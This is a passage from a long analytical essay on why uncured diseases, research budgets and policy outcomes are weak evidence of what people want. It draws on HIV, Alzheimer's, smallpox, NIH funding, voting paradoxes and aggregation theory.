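HIV is hard to vaccinate against mainly because it varies so much. Its subtypes differ genetically by up to 40%, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. The immune system tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of a virus, and in HIV those parts change freely between strains, so antibodies against them work on few other strains, as aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains. In mid-2026, after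 14 years of work, a group of American laboratories reported a vaccine that could produce protective levels of antibodies in monkeys with normal immune systems, though only one monkey reached that level.

Research on HIV drugs went much better. Since the mid-1990s, combinations of drugs have let people with HIV live nearly normal lifespans. But the virus hides in long-lived immune cells and usually returns within weeks if treatment stops, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Train Immune System to Control HIV Without Daily Drugs*. The public feared the same disease throughout, and got very good drugs but no vaccine or cure. Part of the difference may be commercial, since a firm can earn more from pills that patients take every day for life than from a few doses of vaccine. But governments and charities, which paid for much of the vaccine research, had no such reason to prefer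 pills.

### Alzheimer's drug trials from 2002 to 2026

The best-known failure rate in Alzheimer's research, 99.6%, comes from *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong, 2014), which covered trials in a US registry between 2002 and 2012. There were 413 trials of 244 drugs, and drug companies alone funded 78% of the trials. Only one of the drugs, memantine, won approval in that time, and it treats symptoms without slowing the disease. The failure rate excludes drugs that were still in final-stage trials but counts those still in earlier trials as failures.

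Results since then have been better, but not by much. US regulators approved three antibodies against amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains: aducanumab in 2021, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, according to *Drugs repurposing in the experimental models of Alzheimer's disease*. In April 2026 Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, published a review of 17 studies of such antibodies with 20,342 participants. Cochrane judged their effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia after 18 months to be "trivial". Critics replied that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). Averaging those results with the results for lecanemab and donanemab could make these two drugs look less effective than they are. Still,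 nobody claims that either one stops the disease.

The most encouraging recent result is for diranersen, a drug that targets another protein, tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that after 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38% less than patients who started on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale in a mid-stage trial, and larger trials have yet to confirm it. Developers now have 158 Alzheimer's drugs in 192 trials, more than ever before, according to PharmaVoice.

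Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, examined 567 mid-stage and final-stage Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and 2026 and argued that the causes of failure were mainly institutional rather than biological. According to Guth, researchers who had built their careers on amyloid sat on the panels that awarded grants, and firms that had spent heavily on it were unwilling to stop. Eleven of the 12 largest trials targeted amyloid, and all 12 began after journals had published other theories of the disease.

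But much more work is needed to turn a published theory into a drug that works, and Guth's own count weakens the argument. Only 31% of the trials Guth could classify targeted amyloid. The rest tested many other ideas, and nearly all of those failed too, including several of the alternatives Guth lists. Guth attributes those failures to doctors treating patients too late, because changes in the brain begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms. Earlier treatment is scientifically difficult, since a firm would have to find people who will get the disease and follow them for many years.

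Even if Guth is right about the institutions, the lack of a cure is poor evidence of what people want, because patients and their families did not choose the theory that firms tested. The trials are better evidence. A final-stage trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and firms kept paying for them after years of failures. Stubbornness may explain some of that, but firms also expected a working drug to sell extremely well.

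### Why people could eradicate smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter from a history of the campaign, describes smallpox as universally feared and says people took up vaccination eagerly. Even so, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, 181 years after Edward Jenner developed a vaccine in 1796.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals once people were free of it. Its rash was easy to recognise, and infected people without symptoms did not spread it, so health workers could find nearly everyone who might pass it on. Survivors were immune for life and did not keep carrying the virus. The virus also changed little, so one vaccine worked everywhere, as The Open University notes.

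HIV has almost none of these features. A person can carry it for years without symptoms and infect others, hardly anyone's immune system clears it, and no single vaccine has covered its many strains. Other diseases lack some of them. According to Indiana University Libraries, campaigns against malaria and polio are harder because mosquitoes spread malaria and many polio cases are too mild to notice.

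*Lessons and Benefits* lists the severity of smallpox and its ability to spread anywhere as the features that helped eradication most, because they made health authorities in every country pay attention. But smallpox had been killing a fifth or more of its victims for generations, so dread of the disease cannot explain why eradication came in the 1970s and not a century earlier. By the 1950s rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, and most people there had less reason to fear it than their grandparents had.

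The means of fighting smallpox had changed. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a simple forked needle made vaccination easier. Health workers also learned to find each outbreak quickly and contain it, which worked better than people had expected because the disease spread fairly slowly.

Lack of money also delayed the eradication of smallpox. The World Health Organization's members voted unanimously for eradication in 1959 but set aside no special funds, and most countries did little. In 1966 they approved $2.4 million for the following year by a very narrow margin. The campaign that followed cost about $23 million a year and reached the last case in less than 11 years. Before 1967, smallpox survived partly because governments that had voted to eradicate it would not pay for the work. Once they paid, the campaign succeeded because the disease had weaknesses that health workers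 could exploit. HIV vaccine researchers have had money for much longer but have found no comparable weakness in the virus.

### Why a dreaded disease may get little money

A funder who wants to do as much good as possible considers both how much people want a cure and how much closer the money would bring one. A disease that everybody dreads may therefore get very little money if researchers have no promising way to look for a cure.

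Suppose a funder has $50 million to spend on one of two diseases. People dread them equally and would value a cure for either at $10 billion. Researchers know what causes the first disease, and $50 million would raise the chance of a cure by 5 percentage points. Nobody knows what causes the second, and the same money would raise the chance by only 0.1 points. The expected benefits of the $50 million are:

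first disease: $10 billion × 0.05 = $500 million

second disease: $10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million.

The funder should put everything into the first disease. The second should get nothing, even if it were the only disease, because spending $50 million on it would produce only $10 million of expected benefit.

The funder would have switched to the second disease only if people valued its cure more than 50 times as highly as a cure for the first. Even if people dreaded the second disease ten times as much, a funder who served them perfectly would still spend nothing on it. So the budgets are not enough to conclude that people care about the first disease and not the second.

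Funders seem to favor research that is more likely to succeed. In 2014, Cummings and colleagues counted 108 current trials of Alzheimer's treatments and 1,438 of cancer treatments, about 13 times as many. Yet they reported that Alzheimer's cost the American economy more than cancer did. They put the success rate at 19% for cancer drugs and 0.4% for Alzheimer's drugs, and argued that success in cancer had encouraged firms to invest more there. Cancer is also many diseases, each needing its own trials, so even if the success rates were the same, the gap in trials would be a bad measure of how much more people fear cancer.

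The calculation treats the chance of success as fixed, but it depends partly on what funders did earlier. The second disease may look hopeless because nobody ever paid to find out what causes it. A small grant for basic research might reveal the cause and make later grants far more useful, and a good funder would count that benefit. So if a dreaded disease has had no money for decades, even for basic research, a lack of promising approaches is a less convincing excuse. Some promising projects also go unfunded, as neglected tropical diseases and new antibiotics show, and people still dispute which explanation fits the small budgets for anti-ageing research.

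### Whether research is getting harder

Progress against a disease can slow even while people try harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made. It found that research effort was rising substantially while each researcher achieved much less. In the paper's main example, computer chips, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

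If medical researchers are becoming less productive, the number of new cures is a poor guide to how much people want them. Suppose a country doubles its number of medical researchers over 30 years while each becomes half as productive. Cures would arrive at the same rate despite twice the effort.

Economists disagree about whether Bloom and colleagues were right that ideas are getting harder to find, and part of the dispute is about what "harder" means. The OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels to about 150, the same yearly gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would count this slower percentage growth as ideas getting harder to find, but their critics would not, since constant effort still produced a constant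 gain in bushels. The critics' measure seems more sensible for medicine, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a patient who already expects to live to 80.

Later studies dispute the finding with new data. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed American firms' patents over 45 years and found that firms got more patents on average for the same amount of research. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that research in American manufacturing earned higher returns in 2018 than in 1976, though rivals made each innovation obsolete sooner. But Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviewed a range of evidence and mostly agreed with Bloom and colleagues.

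Trial records are much more direct evidence than patents or factory output that HIV vaccines and Alzheimer's drugs are hard to develop, whichever side is right about research in general. Patents and factory output don't measure how hard it is to cure a disease. For example, a firm can patent an Alzheimer's drug that later fails, and that patent counts as much as one on a drug that works.

### Demand that appeared with the treatment

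When scientists do solve the problem, observers can compare what people did before and after. Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. Until about 2011, the standard treatment was up to a year of interferon injections, which often caused exhaustion and depression and cured only about half of patients. Many people who knew they were infected put off treatment, and an observer could easily have mistaken their delay for a lack of concern about the disease.

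In December 2013 US regulators approved sofosbuvir, a daily pill for hepatitis C. Combinations based on it soon cured more than 90% of patients, usually in 12 weeks and with few side effects. The manufacturer, Gilead, charged $84,000 for a course, and its hepatitis C drugs still brought in about $12 billion in 2014 and $19 billion in 2015. Patients had the same disease in 2012, but they had been avoiding the treatment available then, which was based on interferon.

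Sales of Gilead's hepatitis C drugs were an imperfect measure of what patients wanted. Many state insurance programmes for poor Americans would pay only for people whose livers were already badly damaged, so others who wanted the pills went without. By 2018 sales had fallen below $4 billion, because competition had pushed prices down and cured patients no longer needed the drugs. Someone judging by revenue alone would wrongly conclude that people's desire to be rid of hepatitis C had risen sharply and then collapsed within five years.

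Weight-loss drugs followed a similar course. GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. US regulators approved two of them for weight loss, Wegovy in 2021 and Zepbound in 2023. In a Gallup survey of 5,065 American adults, 11% were taking a GLP-1 drug to lose weight in 2026, up from 3% two years earlier, according to Fox LA's *Here's how many Americans say they are now taking GLP-1 drugs*. Another 4% had taken one in the past.

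In 2020 obesity was common and few Americans took any drug for it, but this was weak evidence that most people with obesity did not mind it much. By 2026, millions of them were injecting themselves every week to lose weight. Advertising may have made some people more eager to be thin, but it is hard to believe that the number who wanted to lose weight nearly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, as use of the drugs did. The number of people dieting in 2020 would have been better evidence of how many wanted to lose weight.

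The demand for Wegovy does not prove that people had wanted to lose weight whatever it took. Someone who takes it shows that the weight loss is worth the price and the side effects to her. She may still have preferred staying heavy to spending years hungry. If so, her earlier failure to diet did reflect her preferences, but it did not show that she was indifferent to losing weight.

Price and insurance still keep many people from taking GLP-1 drugs. The health research organisation KFF has polled adults on their use of these drugs for any condition. The share currently taking one rose from 6% in *1 in 8 Adults Say They've Taken a GLP-1 Drug* to 12% in *1 in 8 Adults Say They Are Currently Taking a GLP-1 Drug* (2025). About half of the people in the earlier poll who had taken the drugs said they were difficult to afford. In the later poll, 22% of people aged 50 to 64 were taking one, compared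 with 9% of those 65 and over, as Quartz's *1 in 5 U.S. adults say they've taken Ozempic or similar drugs* reports. Quartz attributes the drop to Medicare, the public insurance for most older Americans, which did not pay for weight-loss drugs. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people care less about their weight after 65.

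## Politics and mistaken beliefs about other people

In 2003, 18 years before regulators approved Wegovy, Congress barred Medicare from paying for weight-loss drugs. Governments make many other decisions about medicine, including how much a country spends on looking for cures.

Governments can also raise money that charities cannot, because taxes stop taxpayers from free riding on one another. In 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American agency for medical research, had a budget of $47.5 billion, or about $140 for each American. Few people would give it that much voluntarily. If citizens set this budget themselves, it would be fairly good evidence of how much they want cures. But they elect politicians who set it along with the rest of government policy, so the budget may not reflect a wish that most people share.

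### Elections fought over many issues

Suppose 90% of a country's voters want to double spending on dementia research and 55% want lower taxes. One party promises to double the spending and raise taxes. The other promises lower taxes and no new research. If every voter cares more about taxes than about dementia research, the second party wins with 55% of the vote and the research budget stays the same, even though at least four in five of that party's voters wanted the increase.

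The winning party could also have promised the research, but that would have used money its supporters would rather have as tax cuts, and it would have gained no votes if nobody chooses a party for its dementia policy. Some economists think democracies are efficient partly because competing parties should adopt any popular cause that has no downside for them. This cause does have a downside, and a cause that most people favour has little influence on an election unless some of them would change their vote over it.

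Bundling can defeat a majority even when voters care equally about every issue. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that most voters can lose on most issues even though a majority decides each one. Here are five voters with views on three questions:

| Voter | More medical research? | New airport? | Lower voting age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | No | No |
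| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eve | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

If the voters decide each question separately, Dev and Eve get everything they want. Ann, Ben and Carla each lose on two of the three questions, so most voters dislike most of the results.

Now suppose that they vote for parties instead, and that each voter picks the party she agrees with on more questions. One party takes the majority's side on every question, and the other takes the opposite side. Ann, Ben and Carla pick the second party, which wins by three votes to two. It refuses the research money, builds the airport and leaves the voting age alone. An observer who took these policies for the wishes of the majority would be wrong about all three, and Ann, who wanted more research, helped to elect the party that refused it. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox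 Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) works through an equivalent case.

Anscombe's paradox requires voters to be fairly evenly split. It cannot occur if the average majority across issues is at least three-quarters, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) calls the "Rule of Three-Fourths". In the example, the average is 60%. The paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). Ann and Dev disagree on two issues out of three.

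The rule concerns the average over all issues, so even a 90% majority for medical research may not protect it. Baharav and colleagues extended the rule to voters who care more about some issues than others, by giving the issues voters care about most more weight in the average. Near-unanimous support for research therefore adds little to that average if hardly anyone considers research a high priority.

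### Whose views predict American policy

Some political scientists think ordinary Americans have little influence even on issues they care about. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which side the main interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

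In a statistical model that included all these groups, the affluent and organised business had substantial influence on policy. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once the model accounted for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, support among average citizens made almost no difference.

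Even if average citizens had no influence, American policy could still be evidence of what they want, because policy that follows the wishes of affluent people also matches those of middle earners whenever the two groups agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reconsidered the results of Gilens and Page and found that the rich and middle earners agreed on more than 90% of policies. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

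Critics also dispute the claim that middle earners have no influence. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, showed that the statistical test Gilens and Page used tends to greatly underestimate middle earners' influence. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that on issues where the middle and the affluent differed, policy was about where it would be if politicians had represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that policy does not match middle-class preferences often enough to satisfy the middle class.

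In earlier work on the same data, Gilens tried to separate the groups' influence by looking only at policies that one group supported by at least 10 percentage points more than the other. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since made the more basic criticism that this restriction produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when an analyst combines the parts. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

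| | Support among the poor | Share of policies adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the rich like more | 30% | 40% |
| Policies the rich like more | 50% | 50% |
| Policies the poor like more | 50% | 30% |
| Policies the poor like more | 70% | 40% |

In both kinds of policy, adoption rises by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20. But if each row contains the same number of policies, an analyst who combines the two kinds will find that the government adopted 40% of policies whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor supported them, so the poor will appear to have no influence.

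In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the original conclusion was so wrong, since Enns himself had found that policies were more likely to become law if the affluent liked them more than other groups did. Enns answered that any such advantage works differently from the one Gilens described, in which policy does not respond to the middle or the poor at all. Enns also noted that the "affluent" in these data are hardly an elite. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The data therefore cannot be used to measure the influence of billionaires.

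The claim that middle earners have no influence now looks too strong, but Enns accepts that these data cannot settle how influence varies with income. A simpler result from Gilens and Page is more useful for judging what uncured diseases show about what people want. The government adopted a change about 30% of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and only about 43% of the time when 80% did. Most proposals fail because American government has many points at which a few people can block them.

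Suppose an observer learns that the government did not adopt a policy and wants to know whether public support for it was narrow or overwhelming. The chance that the policy is not adopted is 70% if support was narrow and 57% if it was overwhelming. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.70/0.57, or about 1.2, the same as for the dirty sink in the office kitchen.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others want

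People who want something may do nothing because they think they are alone in wanting it. The largest study of this kind of pluralistic ignorance is about climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and 89% wanted more political action.

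The interviewers also asked people to guess what percentage of others in their country would say yes to giving 1%. The average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in every country, as Our World in Data reports.

Such mistakes do the most damage among conditional cooperators, who made up half of the Zurich students. Suppose 69 of the 100 households in a village would each give 1% of their income towards a flood wall if they expected at least half the village to join in. They expect only 43 to join, so none of them gives. Each household then sees the empty fund and concludes that it was right about its neighbours. A visitor who concluded from the empty fund that the villagers didn't mind floods would make the same mistake.

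People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so the 69% may be too high. In the paper's supplement, Andre and colleagues used a separate sample of 2,000 Americans to compare people's answers to the 1% question with how much they donated to a climate charity when up to $450 of real money was at stake. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reported in 2025 that researchers in this field routinely make such checks and find that stated willingness to pay and actual donations are correlated. This is good evidence that people who say yes care more than people who say no. It doesn't show that 69% of the world would actually pay, because people who said yes could give more than the others even if everyone exaggerated.

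Exaggeration could also make people's guesses about others seem more mistaken than they are. Someone who guesses 43% may be thinking of what her neighbours would do, though the interviewer asked what they would say. If many of them would say yes and then not pay, her guess could be close to the truth. Some people may also have guessed too low because they had no idea of the percentage. People in that position often guess near 50%, which makes them underestimate any large majority. This cannot fully explain the finding, because the average guess was below 50%.

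The finding probably applies only partly to medical research. Climate change divides political parties in many countries, so people may avoid talking about it for fear of an argument. Few people would hesitate to say they want a cure for cancer. Taxes also fund much medical research, so people don't have to trust others to contribute before they contribute themselves.

Politicians may not fight for research because they underestimate how much voters care about it. In July 2025, while Congress was debating the research budget, Axios (2025) reported that congressional offices were being sent a poll in which 62% of voters said they would be less likely to vote for a member who supported cuts. Whoever sent the poll evidently thought members might not know how voters felt about the cuts.

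### American research funding in 2025 and 2026

That debate makes it possible to compare a research budget with public opinion over the same months. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget for 2026 by 40.6%, to $27.9 billion. Congress instead raised it by 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the new budget was still about 10% below its 2003 peak.

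The number of grants changed much more than the budget did. The table uses budget figures from the Congressional Research Service and grant counts from AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). AAMC represents American medical schools, which depend on these grants. The American fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget | Grants awarded |
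|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $47.3 billion | about 64,000 |
| 2025 | $47.0 billion | just under 58,500 |
| 2026 | $47.5 billion | about 56,600 |

The NIH spent all its grant money in both 2025 and 2026, but it awarded about 12% fewer grants in 2026 than in 2024. One reason is that it began paying for more projects in full at the start instead of year by year. A five-year project that costs $500,000 a year takes $500,000 from this year's budget under the old method and $2.5 million under the new one, so money that used to start five projects now starts one. The fall in grants therefore exaggerates the loss of research, since the NIH won't pay for those projects again in later years. By 2026 the number of new and competing grants had recovered to 2% below its 2024 level.

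The money also arrived late. According to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026), the NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026. A former NIH official told NPR that the health department, the budget office or the White House had stopped awards she had already signed. The administration also changed what the money was for. Research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities lost more than $1 billion, or 29% of its funding, in 2025, while artificial intelligence and machine learning gained $468 million. Cohen reports in *White House to propose 20% cut to NIH funding, sources say* that officials ended or froze more than 1,800 grants and later restored many of them.

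Alzheimer's research shows how misleading a single figure can be. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, said that the institute that funds most of it had awarded 33% fewer new research grants in fiscal 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. But Congress added $100 million for Alzheimer's and related dementias for 2026, as Skinner notes. Someone might conclude that Americans had lost interest in the disease or become more worried about it, depending on whether they looked at the grant count or the budget.

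Surveys give no sign that Americans have lost interest in medical research. In August 2025, 86% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats favoured using taxpayers' money for it, according to AACR's *Voters' Attitudes About Federal Funding for Cancer Research* (2025). AACR, an association of cancer researchers, campaigns for research, as do the groups that commissioned many of the other polls. Pew Research Center does not. Its October 2025 survey, reported in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, found that 84% of adults considered government spending on scientific research worthwhile, up six points since 2023, though 54% of Republicans thought private investment would produce enough progress without it.

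In the polls that Cohen describes, Republican support for cuts to the NIH fell from 47% in 2025 to 35% by March 2026, while opposition rose from 36% to 45%. The wording of a question also makes a large difference. Rutgers University's *Americans Largely Disapprove of Attacks on Science and Medicine, Survey Finds* describes a 2025 survey in which only 15% of Republicans wanted to cut funding for medical research. Some of the 47% may have been expressing support for a president who wanted to cut the NIH, rather than a wish for less research.

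The evidence is mixed on whether funding changed while public opinion stayed the same. Total funding barely changed and opinion shifted slightly in favour of research, so an observer who inferred steady public support from the total would have been right. But the number of grants fell, the money came late and whole topics lost funding without any matching change in what the public said it wanted. The president's proposal would have been the worst guide to opinion, since it called for a two-fifths cut that most voters opposed. The administration asked for another cut, of $5.2 billion, for 2027, but a House committee approved a 0.2% increase in June 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*).

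These events count against the strongest version of the claim that politics hides what people want, because Congress rejected an unpopular cut. But Congress may have had reasons other than the cut's unpopularity. NIH grants support more than 300,000 researchers and staff at over 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions, so a member of Congress can oppose a cut to protect local jobs. Delays affected Republican and Democratic districts about equally.

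In March 2026, 62% of voters told pollsters that the government spent too little on medical research and 8% that it spent too much, yet Congress had just raised the research budget by only 1%. That question did not mention what else the money could buy. ACS CAN (2026), the campaigning arm of the American Cancer Society, asked voters to choose between protecting research and reducing the national debt. Just 13% put cutting spending first even if it meant less money for cancer and medical research. But voters can favor protecting research without expecting to pay more tax themselves, so this is better evidence that they oppose cuts than of how large an increase they would pay for.

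### Countries that wait for others to pay

Taxes stop free riding within a country but not between countries, because there is no world government to collect them. Suppose a research programme would cost $10 billion and produce a cure worth $4 billion to each of ten countries. The cure would be worth $40 billion in total, but any country that paid for the whole programme would lose $6 billion. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore refuse to fund it alone, even if it served those citizens perfectly.

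The countries could agree to pay $1 billion each, and each would then gain $3 billion. But each would do better by free riding on the other nine, so they need a way to enforce the agreement. When countries set their United Nations target for tuberculosis research, yearly spending was less than a quarter of that target.

If one of the ten countries were rich enough to value the cure at $12 billion, it would pay for the whole programme and the other nine would get the cure free. Olson made the same point about small groups in which one member gains a great deal. The United States is in something like this position. The NIH funds more biomedical research than any other body in the world, according to Briefly's *NIH races to spend its 2025 grant money*, and doctors in Denmark can use what its researchers discover. If Denmark spent little on a disease, that would be weak evidence that Danes did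 not fear it.

American spending on medical research isn't a pure measure of how much Americans want cures either. In a March 2026 poll, more than 90% of voters said it was important for the United States to lead the world in medical research. Americans can benefit from cures found in other countries, but they can't lead by leaving the research to others, so the wish to lead gives them a separate reason to pay for it. If rival countries cut their research budgets, a voter who cared only about leading would be content with a smaller American budget, while a voter who wanted cures would have more reason to want a larger one.

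## What economic theory says about reading individuals from group behaviour

Patents, elections and appeals for donations each create a different kind of gap between what people want and what their society gets. Economic theorists have asked more generally how much an observer can learn about people's rankings by watching the group, if every member has a consistent ranking and acts on it.

### The representative consumer

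Economists who study whole economies often replace millions of consumers with one imaginary person, the representative consumer, who buys exactly what the real ones buy in total. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, warned that this person's preferences can be the opposite of the public's. Even if her purchases always match the group's, she may prefer situation A to situation B while every real consumer prefers B to A. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984.

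Jerison (1997) constructed a more extreme case in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*. Two people have equal incomes, and the price of one of the two goods they buy doubles. Each of them would need 75% more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer would need only 12% more. If both incomes also rise by 40%, the representative consumer prefers the new situation even though both people prefer the old one.

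The gap comes from how an observer calculates the representative's needs. If the pair buy 100 units of a good and its price rises by a cent, they need about a dollar more to stay as well off, so the observer can use their combined purchases to add up the compensation in small steps. Partway through the price rise, the first person needs slightly more compensation than the second, but they split it equally, so he gets slightly too little. Jerison chose tastes under which anyone who falls even a little below his original standard of living buys much less of the good. The first person therefore cuts back, the observer adds less money at the next step, and soon the second person falls short and cuts back too. The observer takes their smaller purchases to mean that the price rise barely hurts them, but they are buying less because it has hurt them.

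Such large gaps require unusual tastes. In this example, both people buy more of the other good as they get poorer. In Jerison's 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of the group's income would have made the representative agree with the real consumers. If the representative always spends half her budget on each of two goods, her estimate of the compensation for a doubled price can be wrong by at most about 6%.

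Jerison also proved that some group choices rule out unanimous disagreement. Suppose a village's total income this year would buy everything it bought last year, with money left over. Then at least one villager could afford her own purchases from last year with money to spare, so she is better off this year. Kirman wanted to give the representative consumer "a decent burial", while Jerison thought banishing her would go too far. For small changes in the prices of ordinary goods, Jerison's position seems right. But the example still shows that even when a group behaves as consistently as one person would, an observer cannot assume that its members share its preferences.

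### Rational villagers and an inconsistent village

A group of consistent people may also behave in a way that no consistent person would. Suppose a village has two households, a fisherman's and a baker's. Every week the fisherman starts with 18 fish and the baker with 18 loaves, and they trade at a port where outside merchants set the prices. The fisherman always eats two fish with each loaf, and the baker always eats two loaves with each fish. The price of a fish rises from $1 to $4, while a loaf stays at $1.

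| | Fish at $1 | Fish at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisherman's income | $18 | $72 |
| Fisherman's purchases | 12 fish, 6 loaves | 16 fish, 8 loaves |
| Baker's income | $18 | $18 |
| Baker's purchases | 6 fish, 12 loaves | 3 fish, 6 loaves |
| The village's purchases | 18 fish, 18 loaves | 19 fish, 14 loaves |

When fish cost $1, the village ate 18 fish and 18 loaves, which cost $36, though 19 fish and 14 loaves would have cost only $33. When fish cost $4, it ate 19 fish and 14 loaves, which cost $90, though 18 of each would have cost the same. Neither household's tastes had changed. The higher price had moved income to the fisherman, who eats more fish. Someone who thought of the village as one person would wrongly conclude that it had changed its mind and wanted fish more because fish had become expensive.

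A country's medical spending can mislead in the same way. It may shift from children's vaccines to hip replacements because pensioners have become richer, even if parents care about vaccines as much as ever.

The general result is the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which three economists developed in the 1970s, beginning with Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*. It concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want to have minus the amount they already own. In Gérard Debreu's version, there are finitely many people, each with ordinary consistent preferences and some of every good to start with. As Kirman explains, three regularities carry over from individuals to their total:

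1. A small change in prices does not make excess demand jump.
2. The total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.
3. Doubling every price changes nothing, because only relative prices matter.

No others do, because any pattern of excess demand with these three properties, however strange, could come from some group of rational people, at least as long as no price is close to zero. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1990 that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behaviour has, in general, no implications" (quoted in *Beyond the Mean*, 2024).

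Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that the result holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, so it does not depend on differences in taste. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) attributes the result more to incomes that change with prices. In the village, for example, the fisherman would have bought less fish at $4 if his income had stayed at $18. But Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland showed in 1999 that even with fixed incomes, total market demand can still take almost any form within a small range of prices.

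The theorem proves that a group of rational people could behave strangely, but not that real groups do. Jerison notes that records of total spending over time rarely break the rules of consistent choice. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont, who showed that if people's tastes vary widely enough, total demand is orderly even when individuals do not choose rationally, provided that they stay within their budgets. So whether a country's spending is consistent is only weak evidence of whether its citizens' preferences are.

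### Schelling's model of segregation

Collective outcomes can also be more extreme than individuals want. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which people who are content to live in mixed neighbourhoods end up living apart. He represented two kinds of household with two kinds of coin on a board, and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins usually ended up in clusters much more uniform than his rule required.

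In a simple version with two districts, East and West each have ten households, five red and five blue. Every household is content if at least 40% of its district, counting itself, is its own colour, so at first everyone is content. Then a red household in East swaps homes with a blue one in West to be nearer work. East now has four reds and six blues, and everyone is still content. After another swap of this kind, East has only three reds and West only three blues, each 30% of their district. All six households want to leave, so they trade homes, and each district becomes a single colour.

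No household can undo this alone, because a red household that moved back to East would be the only red one among ten. Even if all twenty households liked an even mix best, they would stay where they were, like the two laboratories that both kept the old format for patient records.

Complete segregation would also occur if every household insisted on 90% of its own colour. An observer who sees two uniform districts therefore learns almost nothing about whether the residents are mildly or extremely intolerant. A district that stayed at five reds and five blues would be much better evidence, because anyone who insisted on a majority of their own colour would be unhappy there.

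In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but this does not establish that such preferences caused segregation in any real city. In the United States, governments and banks kept black families out of many white districts through laws, housing policy and refusals to lend, whatever the families preferred.

Researchers could abandon a disease much as the red households left East. A scientist needs colleagues in her field to share data and check her work. If two of the ten people who study a rare disease retire, a third may move to a larger field, which gives a fourth a reason to go, and so on until nobody is left. Each of the other eight might have stayed if the rest had. An observer who found the field empty could easily conclude that scientists had no interest in the disease.

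### Members who differ in patience

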